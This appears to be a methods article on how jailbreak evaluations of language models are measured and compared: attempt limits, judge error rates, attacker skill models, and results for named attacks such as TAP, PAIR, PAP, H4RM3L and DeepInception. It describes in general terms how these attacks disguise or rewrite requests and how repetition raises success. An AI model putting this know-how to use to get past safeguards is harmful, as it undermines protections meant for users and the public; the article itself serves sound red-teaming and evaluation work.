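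Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as broken if the judge rated that reply a success. GCG improved its string over 500 steps and then sampled a single reply. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to a success rate within 392 attempts, while GCG's 0.31 is for one attempt. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies would contain at least one success 98% of the time. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings that GCG produced during its search. Generation Exploitation might still have scored higher, but the published figures don't show whether it would have.

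Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At low temperatures, successes were concentrated in a few requests, so repeating the others gained little. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised its chance slightly above zero for others, and repeated attempts turned these small chances into successes. Two models tested at different temperatures could therefore look equally safe on one attempt and very different on 49.

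Unequal attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, but sent the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier tests, the best of the 17 methods reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

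The 83% and 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two to agree on most replies. A bigger problem is that many of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two clearly acceptable. Llama 2 had answered 31% of the full list the first time Chu and colleagues asked. So the 83% is good evidence that the original comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence that repetition alone produces harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues offer some support for the claim about repetition. Their experiment used more clearly harmful requests, and one of them read the replies informally and found at least one success in 100 plain attempts for about 42% of requests.

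### Attack sets that favour one model

Developers can train their models to refuse published attacks, so a model's score on a public list depends partly on whether its developer prepared for that list. A model trained to refuse many familiar templates may still comply with a new one. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying the prompts because they expected companies to have patched their models against the exact wording of well-known prompts.

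*aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, scored two models from 2025 for robustness on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. On two tests with fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the target, Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 and 97.1, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 98.8 and 96.8. Against PAIR, an adaptive attack, Grok scored 38 and GPT-5 scored 75. Grok has the higher average on the first two tests, 98.1 to 97.8, but GPT-5 leads by 90.2 to 78.1 when PAIR is included. An evaluator who used only the fixed attacks would therefore have missed Grok's weakness against PAIR, though we can't tell from the scores whether xAI had trained Grok on those fixed attacks.

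An average over attacks can also hide one attack that works very well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports tests of 30 attacks on ten models, all with the same software and judge. Success rates against the newer and stronger models varied greatly between attacks, whereas every attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded at least half the time. Suppose one attack works on 90% of requests against Model X and the other 29 never work, while all 30 work on 10% of requests against Model Y. The averages are 3% for X and 10% for Y, which makes X look safer, but an attacker who makes one attempt with the best attack succeeds 90% of the time against X and 10% against Y.

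Choosing attacks because they beat a particular model biases the test against that model. Suppose X and Y are now equally hard to break. Against each model, half of all attacks never work and the other half work 20% of the time, but whether an attack can work on X is unrelated to whether it can work on Y. An evaluator tries many attacks on X and keeps the successful ones. Every attack she keeps has a 20% chance of working on X again, but half of them never work on Y. When she runs the collection on both models, she succeeds 20% of the time on X and 10% of the time on Y. Anthropic's warning about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which participants had attacked while developing Gray Swan's benchmark, concerns the same bias.

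### A matched comparison of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much the results depend on which attacks an evaluator includes. It updates the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and adds a newer model, Fable 5.1.

Franco used 7,826 requests in ten categories, including privacy and cybersecurity. TAP and PAIR are adaptive. PAP rewrites a request once with a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, and H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, such as encoding the text. An attempt is one complete run of an attack on one request, so one TAP attempt can include many prompts. Five language models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least four confirmed.

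| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and PAP only | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All attempts pooled | 1.96% | 0.93% | 8.19% |

The success rates in the last row, which divide each model's total successes by its total attempts, are misleading because the mix of attacks differed between models. Most of the attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used H4RM3L, which almost never worked and wasn't used on Fable 5.1. This makes Fable 5.1 look about four times as easy to break as Opus 4.8 and nine times as easy as Fable 5. The ratios fall to 1.4 and 3 when the comparison includes only TAP and PAP, which Franco ran in full on all three models. Comparing raw totals would mislead in the other direction, since the 1,315 successes against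 Opus 4.8 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1 make Opus look slightly easier to break.

TAP was the strongest attack against all three models overall, but not in every category. PAIR did better than TAP against Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, and PAP did better against Fable 5.1 on criminal and economic requests. Leaving out TAP would understate the vulnerability of some models more than others. Fable 5.1 looks 18 times as easy to break as Fable 5 when tested with PAP alone, but 1.7 times as easy when tested with TAP alone. A test without adaptive attacks would therefore have made Fable 5 look far better protected than Fable 5.1.

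The mix of requests also affects how models rank. On cybersecurity requests, TAP and PAP succeeded in 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 did worse overall. A company worried about hackers could reasonably choose a different model from one worried about fraud.

Even the TAP and PAP comparison has one mismatch. Both methods use a language model to write the attacking prompts, and Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, which could have raised Fable 5.1's figures if the newer model was a better attacker. Franco notes that a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, but he defends only the direction of the overall difference, not its size.

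The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is cleaner because the attacker, the requests and the judges were the same. Fable 5 had fewer confirmed successes in nine of the ten categories. The exception was misinformation and politics, where Fable 5 had 41 and Opus 4.8 had 37.

Even here, the result depends on whether empty replies are counted. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus. If empty replies are left out, TAP's success rates are almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes mostly from declining to reply. But an attacker who gets no reply has failed, so the rates over all attempts better describe how hard the model is to break. Leaving out empty replies also means comparing the models on different sets of requests, and Fable 5 may have declined the more dangerous ones.

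### How judge errors change the number of attempts

Two evaluations can match in every respect so far and still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognizes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If p is the true chance that an attempt succeeds, then

observed success rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

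Suppose the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 0.001, and the judge recognizes every success but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. In 10,000 attempts there are about 10 real successes and 200 false ones. The evaluator measures about one success per 48 attempts, although the true figure is one per 1,000.

The last column of the next table uses error rates that Timm and colleagues measured for FAR.AI's judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for 600 replies. The judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so its true positive rate (TPR) was 76.4%.

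| True chance per attempt (p) | True expected attempts | As it appears with a perfect TPR and 2% FPR | As it appears with FAR.AI's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 34 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 48 | 42 |
| 0 | Infinite | 50 | 43 |

However safe a model is, the measured number of attempts can never be much higher than 1/FPR, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. With FAR.AI's error rates, two models that actually take 100 and 1,000 attempts to jailbreak would appear to differ by only about 28%. False positives also accumulate when an evaluator counts a request as broken after any success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% FPR would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as broken within 50 attempts if its errors were independent.

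FAR.AI's published counts are less affected by false positives, because a template had to succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests to count as universal. Missed successes are a bigger concern. At the judge's average TPR, a template that worked on every request would appear to work on about 76% of them, barely enough to pass. In biology the judge missed about a third of the successes, so a perfect template would appear to work on about 67% of requests and would usually miss the threshold. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology could therefore be partly due to the judge's errors. These errors can't be the whole explanation, since the same process found ten of them on the older Grok 4.3. The judge may also miss fewer successes when a template works well.

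The 600 replies aren't a random sample of everything the judge scored. Timm and colleagues chose equal numbers that the judge had passed and failed, and two-thirds came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most replies in a full search are failures, so the judge's false positive rate is probably lower there than in the sample, and it probably misses a larger share of successes.

### Errors that differ between models

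Using the same judge for both models doesn't make their figures comparable if the judge's true and false positive rates differ between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, each of which an attack breaks half the time. The judge is right about 80% of replies from both. Its true positive rate is 0.76 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, and its false positive rate is 0.16 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The first model's observed success rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46, and the second's is 0.60.

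Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for harmful behaviour. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), but a language-model judge gave Haiku the higher rate (64% against 36%).

FAR.AI's judge had an FPR of 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for the other models checked. Differences of this size can hide a real gap between two models' attack success rates. Suppose attacks truly succeed 5% of the time against one model and 8% against another, and the judge has a TPR of 76.4% for both. If its FPR is 4.6% for the first model and 2.3% for the second, the observed rates are almost identical, at 8.19% and 8.23%.

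Timm and colleagues conclude that judge errors don't affect their comparison of models. This is plausible for the large gap between Grok and Gemini on one side and Claude and GPT on the other, but the human labels covered Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, not the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The older models were also jailbroken so rarely that there were probably few successes from which to estimate how many the judge missed.

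An evaluator who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true chance:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Correcting the observed success rate for grading errors works well when real successes greatly outnumber false ones, but poorly for a model that is hard to break. If a model's observed rate is 2.4% and the true positive rate is 76.4%, the expected number of attempts needed to jailbreak it is about 740 with a false positive rate of 2.3%, and about 370 with a rate of 2.2%. With a false positive rate of 2.4%, the model appears unbreakable. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 86,000 failed attempts.

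Checking every apparent success takes much less work when a model is hard to break. In the earlier example with 10,000 attempts, people would have to read about 210 replies. Franco did something similar with his panel of judges, which rejected 84.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 but only 6.2% of TAP's against Fable 5.1. Such a check removes false positives but can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

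### Rankings under different judges and attempt limits

Two judges can disagree without either making mistakes, because they may define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack that had a success rate of 96.0% under a keyword judge, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7% under a language-model judge, the lowest. Under a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, the rate was 62.7%.

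No judge was the strictest for every attack. The classifier gave DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, a success rate of 0%, while the language-model judge gave it 37.3%.

Another ranking reversed when researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts but kept the same target and language-model judge. The target was Vicuna, an old open-weight model. The DeepInception attack first got one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. The researchers then allowed each attack up to five replies per request, which reduced the rewriting attack to a single search. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The limit on replies may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack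 also lost four of its five starting points. The researchers ran the experiment once, on 50 requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Someone choosing between two models may only need their order to be right, even if the percentages are wrong. There is good mathematical reason to expect that it often will be. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, and the TPR is higher than the FPR, the observed rate rises whenever the true rate rises. The judge's errors then shrink the gap between the models without reversing it, although a smaller gap takes more attempts to detect.

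Nguyen and colleagues' results support this. Averaging their eight attacks for each target gives the same order of models under all three judges:

| Model | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

FAR.AI's order of models was similarly stable when the researchers changed how they calculated cost.

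Franco tested his own ranking by varying how many of the five judges had to agree.

| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the hardest to break at every threshold. Opus 4.8 is easier to break than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but harder when more are required. Requiring five votes instead of four divides Opus 4.8's rate by 4.2 and Fable 5.1's by only 2, which contradicts Franco's claim that using an identical panel leaves the gaps between models intact. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the apparent successes, compared with 58% to 67% for the others, so a unanimous verdict depends mainly on that judge's verdict.

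These cases suggest that a large difference between models is more likely than a small one to remain when the method changes. But even a large difference doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since Claude Haiku and Sonnet changed places despite differences of 16 and 28 points. To test whether a ranking is stable, an evaluator could have different judges score the same saved replies and check each judge against human labels for each model. She could also leave out one attack at a time, add an adaptive attack if the set has none, and compare the models at several attempt limits, because their order can change as the limit rises.

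She would also need to rule out chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 results for each. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly at the 5% level, and the data couldn't establish the order of the other seven. The researchers didn't correct for testing so many pairs, and about one of the 21 would probably appear different even if all seven models were equally safe. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the requests would show how often each pair keeps its order.

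### A checklist for comparable figures

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues make overlapping recommendations for evaluators who want others to compare their results:

- Define success precisely, and say whether the percentage counts individual attempts or requests broken at least once.
- Use the same requests for both models, and check that a full answer to each one would really be harmful.
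- Give both models the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, and report success at several limits.
- State the exact model versions, the temperature and other settings, and what the attacker could see or change.
- Send the plain requests as many times as the attack is allowed, to separate the effect of the attack from that of repetition.
- Check the judge against human labels separately for each model and attack. Where possible, use a different judge from the one that guided the attack.
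- Repeat complete runs and report how much the results vary.
- Save every prompt, reply and verdict, because without them others usually can't correct a mismatch later.

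## How does the attacker's skill change the number?

Two evaluations that use the same requests, judge and attempt limit can still produce different results if different people carry out the attacks. The expected number of attempts depends on both the model and the attacker. If a novice needs 200 attempts to jailbreak a model and an expert needs 10, neither figure is the model's true value. The statement "a skilled attacker needs 10 attempts" is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what the attacker knew, which tools she had and how much she had practised on similar models.

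### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the difficulty of a jailbreak in hours of expert work. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Against one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on requests about biological misuse. Against another model, released six months later, the expert needed over 7 hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar jailbreak.

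This roughly 40-fold difference is an imprecise estimate. If each time comes from a single search and the chance of success was the same in every minute, two equally well-protected models would produce times at least this far apart about 5% of the time, and a 95% range for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The type of attack needed is better evidence of progress, since a public jailbreak was enough for the first model but apparently not for the second.

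Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team (the group that plays the attacker), calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, roughly 30 times as long as the 10 minutes or so needed for other harmful requests. Davies attributes this gap to companies' deliberate investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. Between the latest models of different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, a 10-fold difference.

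In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably refers to the same test.

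The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 doesn't show that safeguards weakened, because the earlier test covered biology and the later one covered cyberattacks. The attackers had also changed. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, so an expert with the skills of 2025 might have needed much longer than six hours in the 2026 test.

Converting these hours into attempts would also require a log of the prompts, because an expert could send a dozen handwritten prompts in an hour or thousands of generated ones. The Star describes another test, on a system it doesn't name, in which the team responded to a refusal with a program that sent thousands of automated prompts.

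### When the attacker is also a language model

Evaluators can use language models of known ability as attackers, since few could hire hundreds of human testers of known ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, testing more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The attackers were open-weight models, which the researchers first trained to stop refusing, because an attacker that refused to write jailbreaks would look unskilled.

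Each attacker used four methods, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, on 50 requests from HarmBench. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the result for each pair of attacker and target was that of the best method. An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The success rate against a given target fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

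To describe this fall, Panfilov and colleagues converted exam scores and success rates to log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's exam score minus those of the target's. For each target they fitted a line of the form

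log-odds of success = k × gap + b.

The median line, which excludes the targets that fitted the trend badly, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On this line, an attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on 31% of requests. Each extra unit the gap moves in the attacker's favour multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

The researchers used this line to forecast how well people would do against future models, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Putting other target scores into the line gives these predictions:

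| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The researchers conclude that people will become less effective attackers as models improve. This forecast is least reliable for the strongest targets. At a gap of −3.5, the median line predicts a success rate of about 0.1%. The researchers report that success rates below that gap did not exceed 20%, so the actual rates could have been far higher than the line predicts.

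The simulated attackers also started from scratch on every request, whereas people carry a discovery from one request to the next, as Panfilov and colleagues point out. They add that a weak model specially trained in jailbreaking might attack far better than its exam score implies. People could become much worse at breaking a model within 25 attempts and still break it within 10,000, so the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 doesn't refute the forecast. Six hours of work with automated tools allows many more than 25 attempts.

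Exam scores are a poor measure of how well some models resist attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict. Among the other targets, exam scores accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest attack success rate against each model. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no such relationship in data from its competition with Gray Swan, where scores on GPQA, a science exam, accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

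The choice of models and attacks probably explains much of this disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from a model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and gave them all the same safety instruction. A relationship is easier to see across such a wide range, and the shared instruction removed some of the differences in protection. They also took the best result of any attacker, while the institute averaged over attacks selected from the competition. Their newest targets, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much less capable than the models of 2026. The institute's conclusion that investment in safeguards matters more than general capability fits the 40-fold difference in expert time between two leading models.

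One smaller experiment in the study separated skill at writing prompts from skill at recognizing good ones. It kept the model that writes PAIR's prompts fixed and changed the model that judges which prompts are promising. A better judge raised the success rate of the single prompt it ranked highest, but made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted. A skilled attacker's advantage therefore depends on the attempt limit, because recognizing a good prompt matters more to someone who can make only one attempt than to someone who can try them all.

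### Learning during an attack

An expert's chance of success on each attempt isn't constant if she learns as she goes. It may rise at first, because she finds out more from each refusal about what the safeguards react to, and fall once she has tried her best ideas.

Suppose an expert has a 2% chance of jailbreaking the model on each of her first five attempts, while she is finding out how it responds. She then uses what she has learned, and each of her next ten attempts has a 20% chance. After that she has run out of good ideas, and each attempt has a 1% chance.

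| Attempts | Chance per attempt | Searches that get this far | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2% | 100% | 4.8 |
| 6–15 | 20% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 16 onwards | 1% | 9.7% | 9.7 |

The mean is 18.5 attempts, but half of all searches succeed by the eighth. More than half of the mean comes from the one search in ten that continues after the attacker has run out of good ideas. After five failures, she should expect to need about 15 more attempts, fewer than when she started. After fifteen failures, she should expect to need 100 more.

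The estimate also depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator allows per search. Total attempts divided by total successes would settle near 50 with a limit of 5, 9.8 with a limit of 15, and 15 with a limit of 100. The limit of 5 makes the expert look unskilled because the search ends before she can use what she learned, while the limit of 15 leaves out almost all of her unproductive attempts.

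The chance of success per attempt can fall because the attacker runs out of ideas or because some requests are harder than others. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by giving a request the first tester couldn't break to a new tester of similar skill. If the first tester had run out of ideas, the new one should do well in her early attempts, provided her ideas are different. If the request is hard for everyone, she should do badly from the start.

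A rising chance is easier to interpret. If the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next, either the attempts must have become more effective or the model must have become easier to break. A mix of easy and hard requests can't explain the rise, because if each request has a constant chance, mixing them can only make the average chance fall.

Learning from one request to the next also distorts the average. If a tester needs 40 attempts to find an attack that works on her first request and 2 to adapt it to each later one, she averages 5.8 attempts over ten requests and 2.4 over a hundred. If a new tester of the same skill took each request, the average would be about 40. The evaluator could avoid this distortion by reporting the 40 attempts to find the attack separately from the 2 to adapt it to each later request. The institute's expert hours are more like the first figure, because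 they measure the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak.

### Separating the attacker from the model

If two models are tested with different attackers, nobody can tell whether the models or the attackers caused a difference in the results. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore count the system that constructs the attacks as part of the measuring instrument. Comparisons of attack methods have the same problem. Panfilov and colleagues found that Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when all three had the same number of queries. They think Crescendo's strong results in its original paper came from using GPT-4 as the attacker, which was very capable at the time.

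Suppose a novice attacks Model A and succeeds in 10% of attempts, while an expert attacks Model B and succeeds in 20%. Model A appears to take 10 attempts to break and Model B only 5. The evaluator then has each attacker try the other model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% (10 attempts) | 2.7% (37 attempts) |
| Expert | 50% (2 attempts) | 20% (5 attempts) |

Model B is harder to break for both the novice and the expert. The original comparison ranked the models in the wrong order because it used only the novice's result on A and the expert's result on B.

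The four results fit a simple equation:

log-odds of success = skill − difficulty.

Psychologists call this the Rasch model and use it to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Only the difference between skill and difficulty matters, so the evaluator can set the difficulty of Model A to 0. The expert's success rate against A is 50%, so her log-odds are 0 and her skill is 0. Against B her odds are 1 to 4, which gives log-odds of −1.39, so B has a difficulty of 1.39. The novice's odds against A are 1 to 9, which gives a skill of −2.20. The equation then predicts that the novice's log-odds against B are −2.20 − 1.39 = −3.59, a success rate of 2.7%.

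The evaluator needed only three of the four results to work this out. The two original results couldn't separate skill from difficulty, but adding the expert's attempts on Model A made that possible. The fourth result, the novice's success rate against Model B, tests the equation. If she actually succeeded in 10% of attempts, she might know a trick that works only on that model, and a single number for her skill would be misleading.

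Odds are useful here because moving from Model A to Model B divides them by 4 for any attacker. The same move multiplies the expected number of attempts by 2.5 for the expert and by 3.7 for the novice, so "Model B takes 2.5 times as many attempts" is true only for the expert.

In a larger evaluation, every attacker needn't face every model. If one person attacks A and B and another attacks B and C, the results for B connect A with C. The connection is only as precise as the shared results, though. If the expert had made 50 attempts on each model, with 25 successes against A and 10 against B, the standard error of the difference in difficulty would be

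√(1/25 + 1/25 + 1/10 + 1/40) = 0.45.

The 95% range for the factor separating the odds would run from about 1.6 to 9.7, even if the attempts were independent.

A tester who attacks A first will be more skilled when she reaches B, so if everyone takes the models in the same order, the later model will look easier to jailbreak than it is. The evaluator can have half the testers start with each model, and also estimate whether testers do better on their second model than on their first.

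The capability study's formula is related to the Rasch model, but it calculates skill and difficulty from exam scores instead of attack results. Skill is 1.73 times the log-odds of the attacker's score, and difficulty is 0.79 plus 1.73 times the log-odds of the target's score. With 22 attackers facing many of the same targets, the evaluator could estimate both directly from the attack results. The four early Llama models would then receive high difficulty scores and would no longer be exceptions.

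Elo ratings in chess use the same relationship on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. On that scale, Model A and Model B would be about 240 points apart. Chess federations update a player's rating after each set of games, and an evaluator could update an attacker's rating in the same way as the attacker improves. Many participants in public competitions already attack several models, so the organizers could use the competition logs to calculate success rates adjusted for skill.

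### Describing skill in graded levels

Even with a careful estimate of relative skill, we don't know what a score of −2.20 means in practice. Evaluators of smartcards and other security products have long had to define how capable an attacker they are protecting against. They use an international standard, the Common Criteria. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluator gives each possible attack points on five factors, and the total is the "attack potential" that an attacker needs.

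| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 19 for over six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, up to 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
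| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The easiest successful attack determines the result, so a product that claims to resist High attackers fails if one attack worth 21 points works.

In one example from the manual, users choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the weakest case. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits her to 60 guesses an hour, so she needs about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can do this within days, and the manual gives the attack a total of 1 point. (By its own table, easy access should add another point.) Needing thousands of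 attempts can therefore provide very little protection when each one is quick and takes no skill.

Jailbreaks would be hard to grade on this scale. Ten minutes and seven hours both receive 0 points for time, because both are under a day. A seven-hour attack by an expert with unlimited access, public information and standard equipment would score 6 points, which is Basic. If the expert had to write extensive attack software, the equipment would add 4 points and raise the attack to Enhanced-Basic. The 40-fold difference in expert time between the institute's two models would not affect either total. A scale for jailbreaks would need finer divisions below one day.

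An evaluator could make one. Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows changes for different technologies. Smartcard evaluators have made such changes, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), which describes different rating tables and a method that scores identifying an attack as a separate phase. Scoring that phase separately would also suit jailbreaks, because a novice may need only a minute to copy an attack that took an expert a day to invent.

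Graded levels are useful because they describe the whole attacker and not just her speed. But the points are judgments, and two evaluators could disagree about whether someone is proficient or expert. Grades can also go out of date. According to Common Criteria, freely distributed attack tools can remove the need for expertise, so a jailbreak that scores 6 points for expertise could score 0 a few days later if somebody publishes a tool for it. The scales change too. The European Union's guidance for one type of hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, went from version 1.2 in 2023 to version 2 in 2025. A grade should therefore include its date and the version of the scale.

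### Keeping the attacker the same over time

Graded levels describe an attacker, but someone still has to carry out the attacks. One option is a standing panel of experts, like the UK AI Security Institute's team. Experts can respond to unfamiliar safeguards and invent attacks that no existing program would try, so they are the best choice for finding out whether a well-protected model can be broken at all. However, a panel is expensive, and a small one gives an imprecise average. If each search ends at its first success and the chance of success is the same on every attempt, the average from four searches has a relative error of about 50%, and reducing that error to 20% takes 25 searches.

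A panel also improves with practice, which makes newer models look easier to break than they are. The evaluator can correct for this by also timing the panel on an older model. Suppose the panel takes 10 hours to break a model in 2025 and 10 hours to break its successor in 2026, so the two appear equally hard. If the 2026 panel takes 5 hours on the older model, the successor is about twice as hard to break, and the panel has become twice as fast. This works only if the testers haven't attacked the older model before and the company still offers it with its original safeguards.

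An evaluator can keep an automated attacker's skill constant by saving the program and running it unchanged. The saved version must include any language model the program uses, which is easier with an open-weight model than with a commercial one that the provider may update or retire. An automated attacker can also repeat a search often enough to give a precise average. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single chip. This total shows how hard OpenAI searched, but measuring how hard the model is to break also requires the number of jailbreaks found.

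An unchanging attacker falls behind as targets become more capable. On the median line from the capability study, an attacker breaks 31% of requests, or about 16 out of 50, against a target with the same exam score. If later targets are two log-odds units more capable, the prediction falls to 1.4%, or less than one request out of 50. Once the attacker breaks no requests on several models, the test can't rank them. A developer could also train a model against the saved attacker, just as it could against a public list of attacks.

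Replacing the attacker can cause a sudden jump in the opposite direction. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If an evaluator switched to such a technique between testing two models, the second could look much weaker even if its safeguards were stronger. To avoid this, she can run the old and new attackers on several of the same models before retiring the old one. Those shared results link the two sets of scores, as the expert's attempts on both models did in the two-by-two example. She should choose models that the old attacker can still sometimes break, because if it never succeeded, she could tell that the new attacker is better but not by how much.

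## What does a high number of attempts say about real-world safety?

The expected number of attempts describes one attacker working on one request, but a publicly available model has to withstand everyone who tries to jailbreak it. Suppose a model takes 1,000 attempts to jailbreak on average, and 10,000 people each try ten times. Each person has about a 1% chance of success, but together they make 100,000 attempts, which should produce about 100 successes.

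This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same one-in-a-thousand chance. If 1,000 is an average over requests of differing difficulty, there could be many more successes. For example, half the requests might take 100 attempts on average and the other half 1,900. The mean is still 1,000, but 100,000 attempts spread evenly over these requests would produce about 530 successes rather than 100, nearly all of them on the easier half.

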